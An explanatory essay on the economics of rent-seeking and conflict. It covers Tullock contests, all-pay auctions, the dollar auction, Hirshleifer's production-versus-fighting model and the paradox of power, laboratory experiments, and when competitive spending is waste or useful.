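Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, first allowed only whole-number bids, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists if contestants can randomise. For a prize of $3 and r = 3, each of the two contestants bids nothing with probability 1/7, $1 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 3/7. The average bid is about $1.29, so together they use up 86 percent of the prize on average. As the steps between possible bids become smaller, the share used up approaches 100 percent, and it reaches that level when any amount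 is possible. It can't be higher on average, because a contestant can always avoid a loss by bidding nothing.

For two equal rivals, the dissipation rate is therefore r/2 up to r = 2 and stays at 1 for all higher r, including the all-pay auction. Raising r above 2 changes how contestants bid but not how much they waste on average. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) shows that they choose among separate bid levels instead of spreading their bids evenly, as they would in the all-pay auction. With r = 3 and a prize of 100, each bids about 60 with probability 79 percent, about 14 with probability 14 percent, and smaller amounts otherwise. A bid of 35 would be too low to do well against 60 and higher than necessary against 14.

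Both rivals bid 60 in 63 percent of rounds, so together they spend more than the prize more often than in an all-pay auction. When r is just above 2, they overspend in nearly every round, but only by a little.

### Waiting each other out

In a war of attrition, two rivals spend resources for as long as they stay, and the one who stays longer wins. This is an all-pay auction, except that the winner spends only as much as the loser, because the winner can stop as soon as the loser leaves.

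Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each minute costs each rival 1. Staying another minute is worthwhile if the other side has more than a 1 percent chance of leaving during that minute. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each leaves with a probability of 1 percent a minute, which makes the other indifferent between staying and leaving. The contest then lasts 50 minutes on average and costs each side 50, so the expected total cost again equals the prize. But the cost of a single contest has no upper limit. The total exceeds 100 about 37 percent of the time and 200 about 14 percent of the time.

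The same rules also allow an outcome with no waste. If A is sure that B will never leave, A does best to leave at once, and B gets the prize for nothing. So two identical rivals can waste the whole prize or none of it, depending on what they expect of each other.

The economist Martin Shubik turned this kind of escalation into a party game, which he described in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also pays their bid and gets nothing. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why bids can pass a dollar. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid $1. A loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. B then has the same reason to bid $1.10, since stopping would cost B a whole dollar.

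A's 95 cents are already committed, so A need only weigh the extra 10 cents that the next bid would cost. Spending it is worthwhile if B has more than a one-in-ten chance of stopping. The calculation is the same at $5, so the bidding has no natural end. Shubik recommended playing with a large crowd in high spirits, and reported that the bidding did escalate once two people had bid.

Shubik conjectured that the rules alone could make the dollar sell for more than a dollar on average. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that this cannot happen in any equilibrium, so an auctioneer who regularly profits must be benefiting from bidders' mistakes or their enjoyment of the game. They also find that bidders can do better when a third stays in. If only two remain, their escalation can use up everything they hoped to gain. In other equilibria, whoever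 is in third place repeatedly jumps ahead of the two leaders, and all three keep some of the gain.

In the party game, the bids go to the auctioneer, so they are a transfer. Theorists have also modelled arms races as all-pay auctions, according to Amann and Leininger (1996), but there the spending goes into weapons and cannot be recovered.

### How people bid

Millner and Pratt's 1989 experiment also included a version with r = 3, in which participants bid an average of $3.34 each and pairs spent an average of 84 percent of the $8 prize's value. They compared this with the mistaken prediction of 150 percent, so participants seemed to be spending far too little. Baye and colleagues put the correct prediction between 97.5 and 100 percent, which leaves a much smaller gap. They suggest that risk aversion explains the remaining gap, but they did not test this. The experiment also let participants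 add to their bids over a short period, whereas the model assumes that each bids once without seeing the other's bid.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that people overbid in experimental all-pay auctions with more than two players, but not necessarily in those with only two. *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking* (Potters, de Vries and van Winden, 1998) provided one of the early two-player results. Equal contestants already expect no profit in equilibrium, so any overbidding means an average loss.

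Sheremeta's idea that overbidding comes partly from error would fit this pattern. Someone who picks a bid at random between 0 and 100 bids 50 on average, which is also the equilibrium average for two players. With four equal players who all follow the same strategy, the equilibrium average is 25, but random bidders would still average 50 each and together spend twice the prize.

But Chowdhury and colleagues report that people's bids cluster at the high and low ends of the range instead of spreading evenly across it. A more calculating player could exploit this. If half of one's opponents bid 5 and the other half bid 90, a bid of 6 would win half the time and earn 44 on average. The equilibrium can therefore match average spending in two-player contests but still poorly describe how people choose their bids.

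### More intense rivalry can waste less

In every Tullock contest, extra effort by the leading contestant makes the follower's next unit of effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this effect suppression and its opposite empowerment. They treat the all-pay auction as the extreme form of suppression. In a patent race, strong patents let the leader close off a line of research, which is suppression. If patents are weak and ideas spread easily, the leader's discoveries help the follower's research, which is empowerment.

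To allow for both, they use a different contest success function. If A exerts x and B exerts y, A's chance of winning is

½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy)

Here c is the return to the first unit of effort and b is the rate at which returns decline. A positive a means suppression and a negative a means empowerment. Suppose that b and c are 1, the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs ½. When the two contestants exert equal effort, more effort pays until 1 − 2x + ax² falls to ½. This equation has no solution if a is above 2, and contestants then randomise around an average effort of 1/a. The results are:

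| a | Effort of each contestant | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.21 | 21% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.33 on average | 33% |
| 4 | 0.25 on average | 25% |

Moderate suppression makes a lead more valuable, so both contestants work harder. Beyond a = 2, no fixed level of effort is stable. At a = 4, each contestant can exert an effort of 0.5 half the time and none the other half, in which case the pair wastes no more than it would without suppression.

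Sorokin and Matros chose this formula because it is easy to solve, but it gives probabilities below 0 or above 1 when efforts are far apart. They consider the all-pay auction, in which two equal rivals waste the entire prize, the better model of extreme suppression. Their result is a counterexample to the general claim that stronger rivalry always means more waste, but it does not show that the all-pay auction is less wasteful than milder contests between equals.

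Tullock's formula gives another counterexample when the rivals are unequal. With valuations of 100 and 50, total effort is 33.3 at r = 1. At r = 1.3, the two exert 26.7 and 13.4, about 40 in total. In the all-pay auction, the total falls to 37.5 because the weaker rival often stays out.

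## How do rivals divide resources between production and appropriation?

In Jack Hirshleifer's 1988 model, agents fight over what they themselves produce. Its simplest version predicts that two equal agents will put half of their resources into fighting, and ten equal agents will put in 90 percent.

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer compares the choice between production and fighting to a racer's choice between running faster and tripping the opponent. Fighting here includes strikes and lawsuits as well as violence.

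### Four equations

Each agent i starts with resources R_i, such as hours of labour, and divides them between productive effort E_i and fighting effort F_i:

R_i = E_i + F_i

Productive efforts determine total output, Y. In the simplest version, each unit of productive effort makes one unit of output:

Y = E_1 + E_2 + … + E_n

Fighting efforts determine each agent's share of the output, through the same contest success function that Tullock used:

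p_i = F_i^r / (F_1^r + F_2^r + … + F_n^r)

Each agent's income is its share of the total:

income of i = p_i · Y

All output goes into a common pool, so making something gives an agent no special claim to it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest another way to read the shares, in which an agent with a 60 percent share successfully defends 60 percent of what it made and confiscates 60 percent of what the other agent made.

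On either reading, an agent that spends nothing on fighting ends up with nothing if anyone else fights. Wittenberg, in *To Prey or Not to Prey?*, therefore treats claiming as a necessary complement to production whenever others are claiming too. Claiming in this sense includes legitimate acts such as registering a patent or a title deed.

### How much goes into fighting

Suppose two agents have 100 units each and r is 1. If neither fights and they split the output evenly, each gets 100. But A could then take the whole output by spending a single unit on fighting, so B has to spend something too. If B spends 2, A's best reply is 18. That lowers output to 180 but gives A 90 percent of it, or 162. B's best reply to 18 is 42, and A's best reply to 42 is almost 50. The escalation stops when both spend 50, because 50 is the best reply to 50. Each agent then produces only 50, so total output is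 100 instead of 200 and each gets 50.

The general solution comes from comparing what an agent gains and loses by moving one unit from production to fighting. When all n agents have the same resources R and fight equally hard, the extra unit raises the agent's share by r(n − 1)/(n²F), and the output at stake is n(R − F). The loss is one unit of output, but the agent would have received only 1/n of it. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

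r(n − 1)(R − F) / (nF) = 1/n

and therefore

F = r(n − 1)R / (1 + r(n − 1))

Dividing F by R gives the appropriation share:

| Agents | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 95% |

The shares are high because most of the output an agent gives up to fight would have gone to others. With ten agents, one that stops producing for an hour loses only a tenth of the output it would have made. When r is 1, total output is 100 however many agents there are, so ten agents with 1,000 units between them produce no more than one agent would alone.

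Wittenberg points out that a society's overall wealth and productivity don't affect these shares. If every field yielded twice as much grain, rivals would have twice as much to lose by fighting and twice as much to win.

The two-agent equilibrium, in which each agent puts 50 units into fighting, also involves the most fighting that best replies allow. The best reply to any other level of fighting, higher or lower, is less than 50. Against a rival who puts all 100 units into fighting, the best reply is 41, because the agent must produce everything there is to share. Wittenberg proves that this holds whenever total output is the sum of the agents' outputs.

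### What changes when contestants make the prize

Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, compares Hirshleifer's model with contests for a fixed prize. Each extra agent in Hirshleifer's model brings resources that can add to output, so incomes fall more slowly as numbers grow than they do when the prize is fixed. When r is 1, going from two contestants to ten cuts each one's expected gain from a fixed prize of 100 from 25 to 1. In Hirshleifer's model, where each agent has 100 units of resources, the same change cuts each agent's income from 50 to 10.

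As the group grows, each contestant's effort in the contest for a fixed prize falls from 25 to 9, because it spends its own money and has a small chance of winning. In Hirshleifer's model, each agent's fighting effort instead rises from 50 to 90. An observer could therefore tell which kind of contest an agent was in by measuring its effort as the group grew.

The dissipation rate also no longer has a limit. Contestants for a fixed prize can avoid a loss by staying out, but in Hirshleifer's model an agent that doesn't fight loses everything it has made. Total fighting effort divided by total output is r(n − 1). When r is 1, this ratio is 1 for two agents and 9 for ten. The ten agents spend 900 units fighting over an output of 100, even though none of them is making a mistake.

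Very decisive contests are simpler in this model than in Tullock's because agents never have to randomise. As an agent fights harder, each further unit of effort raises its share by a smaller percentage and lowers output by a larger one, so it always has a single best reply. At r = 3, for example, two equal agents each put 75 percent of their resources into fighting.

### The paradox of power

Now suppose that A has 120 units and B has 80, with r still at 1. Both face the same trade-off, because a unit of fighting effort raises either side's share by the same amount, and a unit of production adds the same amount to the pool. Both therefore devote 50 units to fighting. A produces 70 and B produces 30, and each gets 50.

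Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Conflict has removed the richer side's advantage, although one would expect that side to use its resources to become richer still. A puts 42 percent of its resources into appropriation and B puts in 63 percent. B is no more aggressive by temperament, since it would behave exactly as A does if they exchanged endowments. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) suggest in *The Paradox of Power* that the paradox helps explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

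Incomes are equal only as long as the poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's fighting effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the poorer side must have more than r/(r + 2) of what the richer side has, which is a third when r is 1. Below that level, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still falls short. The following results are for a combined endowment of 200 and r = 1:

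| Endowments | Fighting effort | Appropriation shares | Output | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 50% and 50% | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 120 and 80 | 50 and 50 | 42% and 63% | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 150 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 33% and 100% | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 160 and 40 | 49 and 40 | 31% and 100% | 111 | 61 and 49 |
| 190 and 10 | 35 and 10 | 18% and 100% | 155 | 121 and 35 |

Even in the last row, the poorer side narrows the gap. It starts with a nineteenth of the richer side's resources and ends with more than a quarter of the richer side's income. The gap widens only if the contest is more decisive. With endowments of 160 and 40, incomes are 69 and 30 at r = 2, which is still more equal than the endowments. At r = 4 they are 84 and 15, so the richer side's advantage grows from four to one to more than five to one.

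The table also shows that inequality does not affect the loss until the poorer side stops producing. Wittenberg proves that the fraction of potential output lost is r/(r + 1) in every equilibrium where both sides produce something, whatever their wealth, productivity or skill at claiming. Once the poorer side stops producing, the loss shrinks as inequality grows, because that side can do little damage and would produce little if it worked. Wittenberg concludes that very unequal societies may lose less to conflict than equal ones. Wittenberg's example is South Africa, where, on this account, crime became a notable problem for richer people only when poorer people gained access to weapons and lawyers. The article presents no crime data to test this.

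The amount transferred is again a poor measure of the total loss. With equal endowments, each agent ends with the 50 units it produced, so there is no net transfer, but half of the potential output is lost. With endowments of 150 and 50, the richer agent produces 100 units and loses 50 of them to its rival. The total loss is the same in both cases, although only the second looks like robbery.

When rivals fight over what they produce, the more productive one can end up with the lower income. Suppose that A and B each have 100 units of effort, and that A makes four units of output per unit of effort while B makes one. Each unit of effort spent on fighting reduces total output by four units if it is A's and by one if it is B's, so A specialises in production. A spends 42 units on fighting and B spends 83. Total output is 250, of which A makes 233, but B gets two thirds of the total, even though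 A's higher productivity would give it the higher income in an ordinary market. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain this as comparative advantage applied to fighting.

All of these examples assume that one agent's work can replace the other's. Hirshleifer's full model drops that assumption. As Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, writes it out, the production function for two agents is

Y = A(E_1^(1/s) + E_2^(1/s))^s

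where A is a measure of productivity and s is a measure of how much the two kinds of work depend on each other. When s is 1, the efforts simply add up. When s is higher, each agent's work is worth more in combination with the other's, as when one grows grain and the other mills it.

This weakens the paradox. With endowments of 120 and 80, r = 1 and s = 2, the richer agent spends 53 on fighting and the poorer one 45, so the richer gets 54 percent of the output instead of half. The poorer agent contributes less work, so diverting one more unit of it to fighting would reduce output more than if the richer agent did the same. The gap between them still narrows, because 54 percent is less than the 60 percent of resources the richer agent began with.

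Interdependence does not reduce fighting between equal agents. If two farmers have 100 units each and r is 1, each puts half into fighting at any value of s. A higher s raises the value of what they give up by fighting and the value of what they can seize by the same proportion.

### When is no fighting an equilibrium?

With Tullock's formula, agents who meet only once cannot stay at peace, because the smallest force defeats an unarmed rival completely. Skaperdas showed in 1992 that under other success functions, peace can be an equilibrium even in a single encounter if a small amount of fighting achieves little and the agents are similar enough in productivity.

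Suppose two agents have 100 units each, do not fight, and split the output of 200 evenly. If A moves one unit into fighting, output falls by one and A bears half of that loss. A gains only if the move raises its share of the 200 by more than half a unit, or a quarter of a percentage point. If the first unit of fighting would raise either agent's share by less than that, both put everything into production.

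Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a success function that allows this, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

p_A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F_B − F_A)))

Here k is the effectiveness of fighting, and the first unit A spends on fighting raises its share by about k/4. Peace is therefore an equilibrium when k is 0.01 or less. Above that, each agent spends 100 − 1/k on fighting, which is 20 when k is 0.0125 and 50 when k is 0.02. Halving k from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the share of resources spent on fighting from 50 percent to zero, while halving r from 1 to 0.5 in Tullock's formula lowers it only from 50 to 33 percent.

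The same comparison gives the condition on productivity. If A makes four units of output per unit of effort and B makes one, peaceful output is 500. Moving the first unit of effort from production to fighting loses four units of output if A does it and one if B does. B will fight if that unit raises its share by more than 0.1 percentage points, while A will fight only if its share rises by more than 0.4 percentage points. The less productive agent is therefore the first to fight.

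Which function is more realistic depends on what an unarmed side can do. Wittenberg, following Hirshleifer, considers the ratio form most suitable where the sides know a lot about each other and have nowhere to hide. If farmers can bury their grain, one bandit with a knife will not find all of it, so the difference form is more realistic.

### Attack and defence

In Hirshleifer's model, the same fighting effort both seizes resources and defends them. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim separated the two activities, which is useful because some defences, such as locks, can't be used to seize anything. *Anarchy in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) uses a version of this approach in which each person chooses to be a producer or a predator. Producers divide their time between production and defence, while predators spend all of theirs on predation.

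Let P be the number of predators per producer, and let D be the hours that producers spend on defence for each hour of production. Producers together keep a fraction

D / (D + θP)

of what they make, where θ is the effectiveness of predation relative to defence. Each producer takes the number of predators as given, and the best level of defence works out as D = √(θP). People are willing to be either producers or predators only if both earn the same, which requires D = θ. Together these conditions give P = θ.

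When θ is 1, half the population preys on the other half, and the producers spend half their time on defence. A quarter of everyone's time goes into production, so the appropriation share is 75 percent. When θ is 0.25, a fifth of the population are predators, producers spend a fifth of their time on defence, and the share falls to 36 percent.

Producers could do better by agreeing to defend themselves slightly more than this. If D is just above θ, predation earns less than production and nobody chooses it. With θ = 1, everyone would produce for half the day and guard for the other half, and incomes would double. No producer will do this alone, because one person's extra defence barely affects how many others choose predation. The agreement would stop theft entirely, but the appropriation share would fall only from 75 to 50 percent.

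### Secure property and norms

Hirshleifer's model puts everything that anyone makes up for grabs. In most societies, laws and customs protect the greater part of it. Suppose that an agent is certain to keep a fraction σ of its own output, so that only the rest goes into the common pool. When r is 1, fighting effort becomes

F = (1 − σ)(n − 1)R / n

With σ = 0.8, each agent spends 10 on fighting instead of 50 when there are two agents, and 18 instead of 90 when there are ten. Security reduces fighting in two ways. There is less to seize, and an agent that stops producing bears more of the loss, since most of the output it gives up would have been its own.

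Skaperdas and Vaidya stress that enforcement by the state and by private citizens remains expensive even where property is reasonably safe. If each of the two agents spends 20 units on police who make 80 percent of output secure, it spends 8 of its remaining 80 units on fighting and has an income of 72. This is much better than the 50 it would have without police, but the appropriation share, including the cost of the police, is still 28 percent. If the police cost each agent about 44 units, the agents would be no better off than without them.

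Norms can work in the same way as police, at less expense. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that the costs of conflict vary between places partly because norms of behaviour and bargaining do. Wittenberg treats norms as an influence on r. Where people believe strongly in equality, a person who claims more than others gains less by it, so r is low. Practical conditions also affect r. Where people cannot store or transport much grain, seizing a lot of it is less useful, so r is lower than in a country with granaries.

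Agents who expect to meet again may also cooperate without any outside authority. Wittenberg suggests that both produce at full capacity until one fights, after which both return to the usual equilibrium for good. In the example with 100 units each, both agents get 100 a round if they follow this rule. An agent that breaks it gets nearly 200 once and 50 in every later round. Cooperating is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least two thirds.

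But a long future can also make conflict worse. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that winning a war may weaken a rival for many years, whereas a settlement has to be renegotiated repeatedly. An agent that cares about the future may therefore prefer open war to a settlement that would be better for both sides today. The argument that repeated dealings encourage cooperation assumes that a round of fighting leaves both sides as strong as before, but many real fights weaken at least one side.

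### Do people behave this way?

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 participants. In each round, both members of a pair divided their endowments between production and appropriation. Some participants kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners every round. Their choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation. According to Duffy and Kim's summary, people produced less when the contest favoured appropriation more strongly. Duffy and Kim also report that under some versions of the contest the gap in incomes was smaller than the gap in endowments, which is the weaker form of the paradox of power.

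The participants cooperated somewhat more than the equilibrium predicts. They did so more when partners stayed together, and more in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. Durham and colleagues interpret this as learning to cooperate. It fits the argument about repeated encounters, although 16 rounds with the same person are far more favourable to trust than a dispute among many strangers.

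Duffy and Kim studied larger groups. In each of three sessions, ten students played 30 rounds, choosing each time whether to be producers or predators, though the options had neutral labels. Predation was 3.4 times as effective as defence. Given the options available, the predicted outcome was seven predators and three producers who spent 70 percent of their time on defence. Over the last ten rounds, slightly more than seven participants chose predation on average, and the producers spent only 56 percent of their time on defence. In one session, defence averaged just 29 percent over those rounds, and twice in that session all ten participants chose predation, so nobody produced anything.

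In three other sessions, an eleventh participant set the level of defence for all producers and earned the same as they did. This "government" was predicted to choose 80 percent and end predation. Over the last ten rounds, defence averaged 79 percent and the number of predators fell to 0.57. Predicted earnings per round were $1.20 for everyone, compared with $0.41 for a producer and $0.60 for a predator without a government. All three governments also tried lowering defence to 70 percent in the hope that people would keep producing, but had little success.

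The government got people to stop stealing, but they still spent 80 percent of their time on defence, which counts as appropriation. The predicted appropriation share without a government was 91 percent. The government in this experiment also had no reason to exploit the producers, since its pay was tied to theirs.

In *Security of Property as a Public Good*, Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and colleagues (2012) recruited 555 students in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States, and put them in groups of five for 24 rounds. In each round, every participant divided ten tokens between production, theft and protection. The first token spent on production earned 15 units of wealth, and each further token earned less, down to one unit for the tenth. A token spent on theft took ten units from a chosen victim if the theft succeeded. Each token the victim spent on protection lowered the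 chance of success by ten percentage points.

In equilibrium, people who care only about their own earnings put three tokens into production, seven into theft and none into protection. They forgo protection because a token of it saves only seven units when seven theft tokens are aimed at the average person, whereas the same token could steal ten. Each person would earn 39 units a round, compared with 70 if everyone put all ten tokens into production.

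Participants spent an average of 4.3 tokens on production, 2.9 on theft and 2.9 on protection, and earned 46.6 units. They stole less than half as much as predicted but protected themselves far more than predicted, so appropriation (theft and protection combined) took up 57 percent of their tokens instead of the predicted 70. Campos-Ortiz and colleagues found evidence that some people had moral reservations about stealing, and that people who stole protected themselves against retaliation.

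People overspend in lottery contests, but in this experiment they spent less on appropriation than the equilibrium predicts. Error could contribute to both results. The equilibrium puts 70 percent of the tokens into appropriation, and a confused participant who divided them evenly among the three activities would put in 67 percent. Confusion could explain part of the low spending and much of the protection, which the equilibrium does not predict. It would not explain how people responded when the rules changed.

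In one variant, participants could voluntarily contribute tokens to a common fund, and each token raised the whole group's protection by six percentage points. Contributions averaged only 0.4 tokens, but theft fell to 2.0 tokens and production rose to 4.8. In another variant, groups could vote to make contributions compulsory, and majorities did so 64 percent of the time. When a group required the efficient contribution of two or three tokens from each member, production rose to 6.05 tokens and earnings to 58.8 units. The appropriation share was about 40 percent, including the compulsory contributions.

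Behaviour also differed between countries. In the first round of the version without a common fund, before anyone had seen how the others behaved, 38 percent of the American participants stole nothing, compared with 29 percent of the Austrians and 7 percent of the Mongolians. Participants from countries with more trust put more into production, and those from countries with better political institutions were more willing to vote for compulsory protection. This is weak evidence that norms cause the difference, because the study covered only five countries, too few to separate the effect of trust from the effects of wealth, institutions or the choice of university.

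*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010) reports an experiment in which property norms formed in the laboratory. Participants could specialise and trade, but they could also freely take each other's goods, and nobody enforced ownership. Some groups nevertheless came to respect property, after members persuaded one another that everyone would gain if they all stopped stealing. When participants could also use private protection, outcomes tended to be worse. Theft in this experiment uses up no resources, so it does not add to the appropriation share, but any resources used to guard against it do.

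## How can the same behaviour be waste in one setting and useful competition in another?

Two firms competing for customers can face the same choices and payoffs as two lobbyists competing for a licence. The firms and the lobbyists will then behave the same way, although the firms supply people with goods and the lobbyists supply nothing. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know what happens to people other than the competitors.

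### A market with the payoffs of a contest

Suppose that customers always spend a total of 100 on some good. If firms make Q units between them, the price is P = 100/Q. Each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that makes q units sells them for q · 100/Q, so its profit is

100 · q/Q − q

This is also a contestant's expected gain in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, with output in place of effort. Menezes and Quiggin (2009), in *Markets for Influence*, credit Okuguchi and Szidarovszky with showing in the 1990s that Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, can match a Tullock contest.

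Two firms therefore make 25 units each, and ten firms make 9 each. As the number of rivals rises from two to ten, total spending rises from 50 to 90 and the rivals' combined gain falls from 50 to 10. If the rivals are lobbyists, the extra 40 of spending makes society 40 poorer. If they are producers, it pays for 40 more units of the good. The price falls from 2 to 1.11, so customers get 90 units for the 100 they used to spend on 50. The 51st unit is worth almost 2 to its buyer and the 90th is worth 1.11. Together, the 40 extra units are worth 100 × ln(90/50), or about 59.

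| Change when ten rivals replace two | Lobbying contest | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | +40 | +40 |
| Rivals' combined gain | −40 | −40 |
| Customers' gain | none | +59 |
| Society as a whole | −40 | +19 |

A truce also has opposite effects in the two settings. Two lobbyists who agree to spend nothing and toss a coin save 50 between them. Two firms that form a cartel and agree to make a single unit can sell it for 100 and share a profit of 99, but their customers lose about 391.

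The match is exact only because customers spend 100 whatever the price. Menezes and Quiggin note that in most markets, the firms' choices determine both the size of the prize (total revenue) and each firm's share of it.

Menezes and Quiggin also make the reverse comparison, treating a contest as a market for influence. Candidates in an election, for example, might buy votes at a price that rises with the number they buy. If two candidates compete for a prize of 100 and each chooses a budget, they spend 50 in total, as in Tullock's model. If each instead chooses how many votes to buy, they spend only 33.3. A candidate has more reason to spend when the rival's budget is fixed, because spending more raises the price and leaves the rival with fewer votes. This doesn't happen if the rival has committed to a number of votes. If the candidates compete by naming a price per vote, they spend the whole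 100. Total spending therefore depends on whether candidates choose budgets, numbers of votes or prices, even when votes decide the outcome in the same way.

A learning algorithm that receives only its own payoffs gets the same information in a market as in a contest. In *Learning in Markets*, Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021) study markets and contests together, including blockchain mining, in which computers compete for the reward for adding records to a shared ledger. They prove that if each firm keeps adjusting its output in whichever direction raises its profit, total output can fluctuate chaotically, even when all the firms are identical. They propose a more stable rule, under which each firm reinvests what it earned in the previous round, as far as its capital allows.

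With one good and enough capital, this rule brings total spending to 100 after one round, because the firms' revenues always add up to 100. In the market, that is the outcome of perfect competition, with price equal to the cost of production, but in a lobbying contest it uses up the entire prize. A designer who wants a well-behaved algorithm therefore needs to know which setting it will run in.

### Inventors and rent seekers

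In *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, Baye and Hoppe (2003) identify conditions under which research tournaments and patent races are strategically equivalent to rent-seeking contests, meaning that players have the same incentives and so make the same choices in equilibrium.

In a research tournament, the best design wins. Suppose the prize is 100, each unit of spending pays for one attempt, and the quality of every attempt is a random draw from the same distribution. If A makes 30 attempts and B makes 10, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability 30/40. This is Tullock's formula with r = 1.

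In a patent race, the first to make a discovery wins. Suppose that the patent is worth 100, and that each unit a firm spends adds 0.01 to the number of discoveries it can expect to make per year. If A spends 30 and B spends 10, A contributes three quarters of the combined rate of discovery, and so has a 75 percent chance of being first. When firms don't mind waiting, A's expected gain is again the same as in a lottery contest. If they discount future income by 5 percent a year, it becomes

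100 · x_A / (x_A + x_B + 5) − x_A

where x_A and x_B are the amounts the firms spend. In equilibrium each firm spends 24.8 instead of 25, so the effect on behaviour is tiny. But this is now a contest over a prize that grows with total effort, because more research brings the patent sooner.

*Strategically equivalent contests* points out that equivalent games lead to the same efforts but may give the players different payoffs. Suppose each unit A spends on research also gives B knowledge worth half a unit, and vice versa. A cannot affect what it learns from B, so its best choice stays the same. Both firms still spend 25, but each now gains 37.5 instead of 25. Someone who saw only their spending could not tell how much they or anyone else had gained.

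### Where does the money go?

Some of rivals' spending uses up resources, and some only transfers them to someone else. Suppose two firms want a licence. Each knows only its own valuation, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

If the government sells the licence in a first-price auction, each firm submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. In equilibrium, each firm bids half its valuation. The higher of the two valuations averages 66.7, so the winner pays 33.3 on average.

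If officials instead give the licence to whichever firm lobbies harder, the contest is an all-pay auction. A firm with valuation v now spends v²/200 in equilibrium, which is 32 for a valuation of 80 and 8 for a valuation of 40. To check this, suppose that a firm spends as if its valuation were w. It wins with probability w/100 and pays w²/200, so its expected gain is

v · w/100 − w²/200

This is largest when w equals v, so no firm gains by spending a different amount. Each firm spends 16.7 on average, and the two together spend 33.3.

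In both cases, the firm with the higher valuation wins and the two firms together keep an average gain of 33.3. With the auction, the government also has 33.3 to spend on roads or tax cuts, which brings the total gain to 66.7. In the lobbying case, the firms spend that amount on lobbying, so the total gain is only 33.3. The all-pay rule itself does no harm, because the result would be as good as that of the first-price auction if both firms had to pay their bids into the treasury.

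Lobbying uses up only half of the winner's valuation here because private information leaves the winner with a margin. In an all-pay auction between two equal rivals who know each other's valuations, the bids use up the entire prize. Average payments are equal under the two rules, a result economists call revenue equivalence. Frankel and Kartik use it to show that costly signalling works like an all-pay auction.

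Lobbying fees are only partly a transfer, because the lobbyist gives up time to earn them. If a lobbyist charges 100 an hour and could have earned 80 an hour designing bridges, society loses 80 worth of engineering and only the remaining 20 is a transfer. Similarly, part of what an AI agent pays a cloud provider covers electricity and worn-out chips, and only the provider's profit is a transfer.

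The dissipation rate can therefore be misleading when it includes transfers. In an example from Menezes and Quiggin, several companies compete to take over a firm with many small shareholders. If they compete on price, they end up paying as much as they hoped to gain. This counts as full dissipation, but the money goes to the people who sell their shares. If the buyers spent the same money on lawyers and publicity campaigns, most of it would be a real cost rather than a transfer. Menezes and Quiggin suggest that regulators who want to protect shareholders might require price competition. The buyers would rather compete on the number of shares they acquire, because that costs them less.

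### What do outsiders get?

The customers in the first example gained because the rivals' effort took the form of goods. Skaperdas and Vaidya's definition of pure conflict excludes such cases, since it requires that third parties receive no benefit. It is harder to say whether litigation meets this requirement.

Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a contest of persuasion in which the court tends to favour the truthful side. If the court cannot tell who is right, each side has an even chance of winning when both spend the same amount, and each spends 25 on a claim worth 100. If the truthful side has an 80 percent chance of winning at equal spending, each spends only 16. When the court is better at telling who is right, it therefore makes fewer mistakes and both sides spend less.

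In this model, however, the truthful side would also win 80 percent of the time if neither side spent anything, so the 32 that the parties spend doesn't make the court more accurate. Litigation benefits outsiders only if the spending uncovers evidence that the court would otherwise lack, such as a forged signature, or produces a ruling that helps other people settle their own disputes. Spending to overwhelm the other side with paperwork does neither.

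Advertising can also be useful or wasteful depending on the setting. Suppose two bakeries sell the same loaf, one for 3 and the other for 2, and people in one part of town know only the more expensive shop. An advertisement for the cheaper shop saves them 1 on every loaf. If everyone already knows both shops and the prices are equal, the bakeries can still use posters to win customers from each other, but matching campaigns leave every customer with the same bread at the same price. Some of the spending may still benefit others, because advertising pays for newspapers and television programmes.

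### Does the effort add more than it costs?

Even effort that increases the prize can be wasteful. Corchón allows for a prize that starts at a fixed value and grows with the contestants' efforts. Suppose the prize is worth 100 plus half a unit for every unit of effort. In equilibrium, two contestants exert 50 units each, instead of the 25 they would exert if the prize stayed at 100, and the prize grows to 150. After subtracting their effort, they have 50 left between them, the same as with the fixed prize. Effort is more rewarding when it increases the prize, so they exert more of it, and the extra effort cancels the increase.

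In research, early effort often adds more than it costs and later effort adds less. Suppose X units of research on a problem, each costing 1, create a total value of 20√X, and researchers share this value in proportion to their effort. A single team would choose X = 100, creating a value of 200 at a cost of 100, which leaves 100. Two rivals together spend 225 and create 300, which leaves 75. Ten rivals together spend 361 and create 380, which leaves 19.

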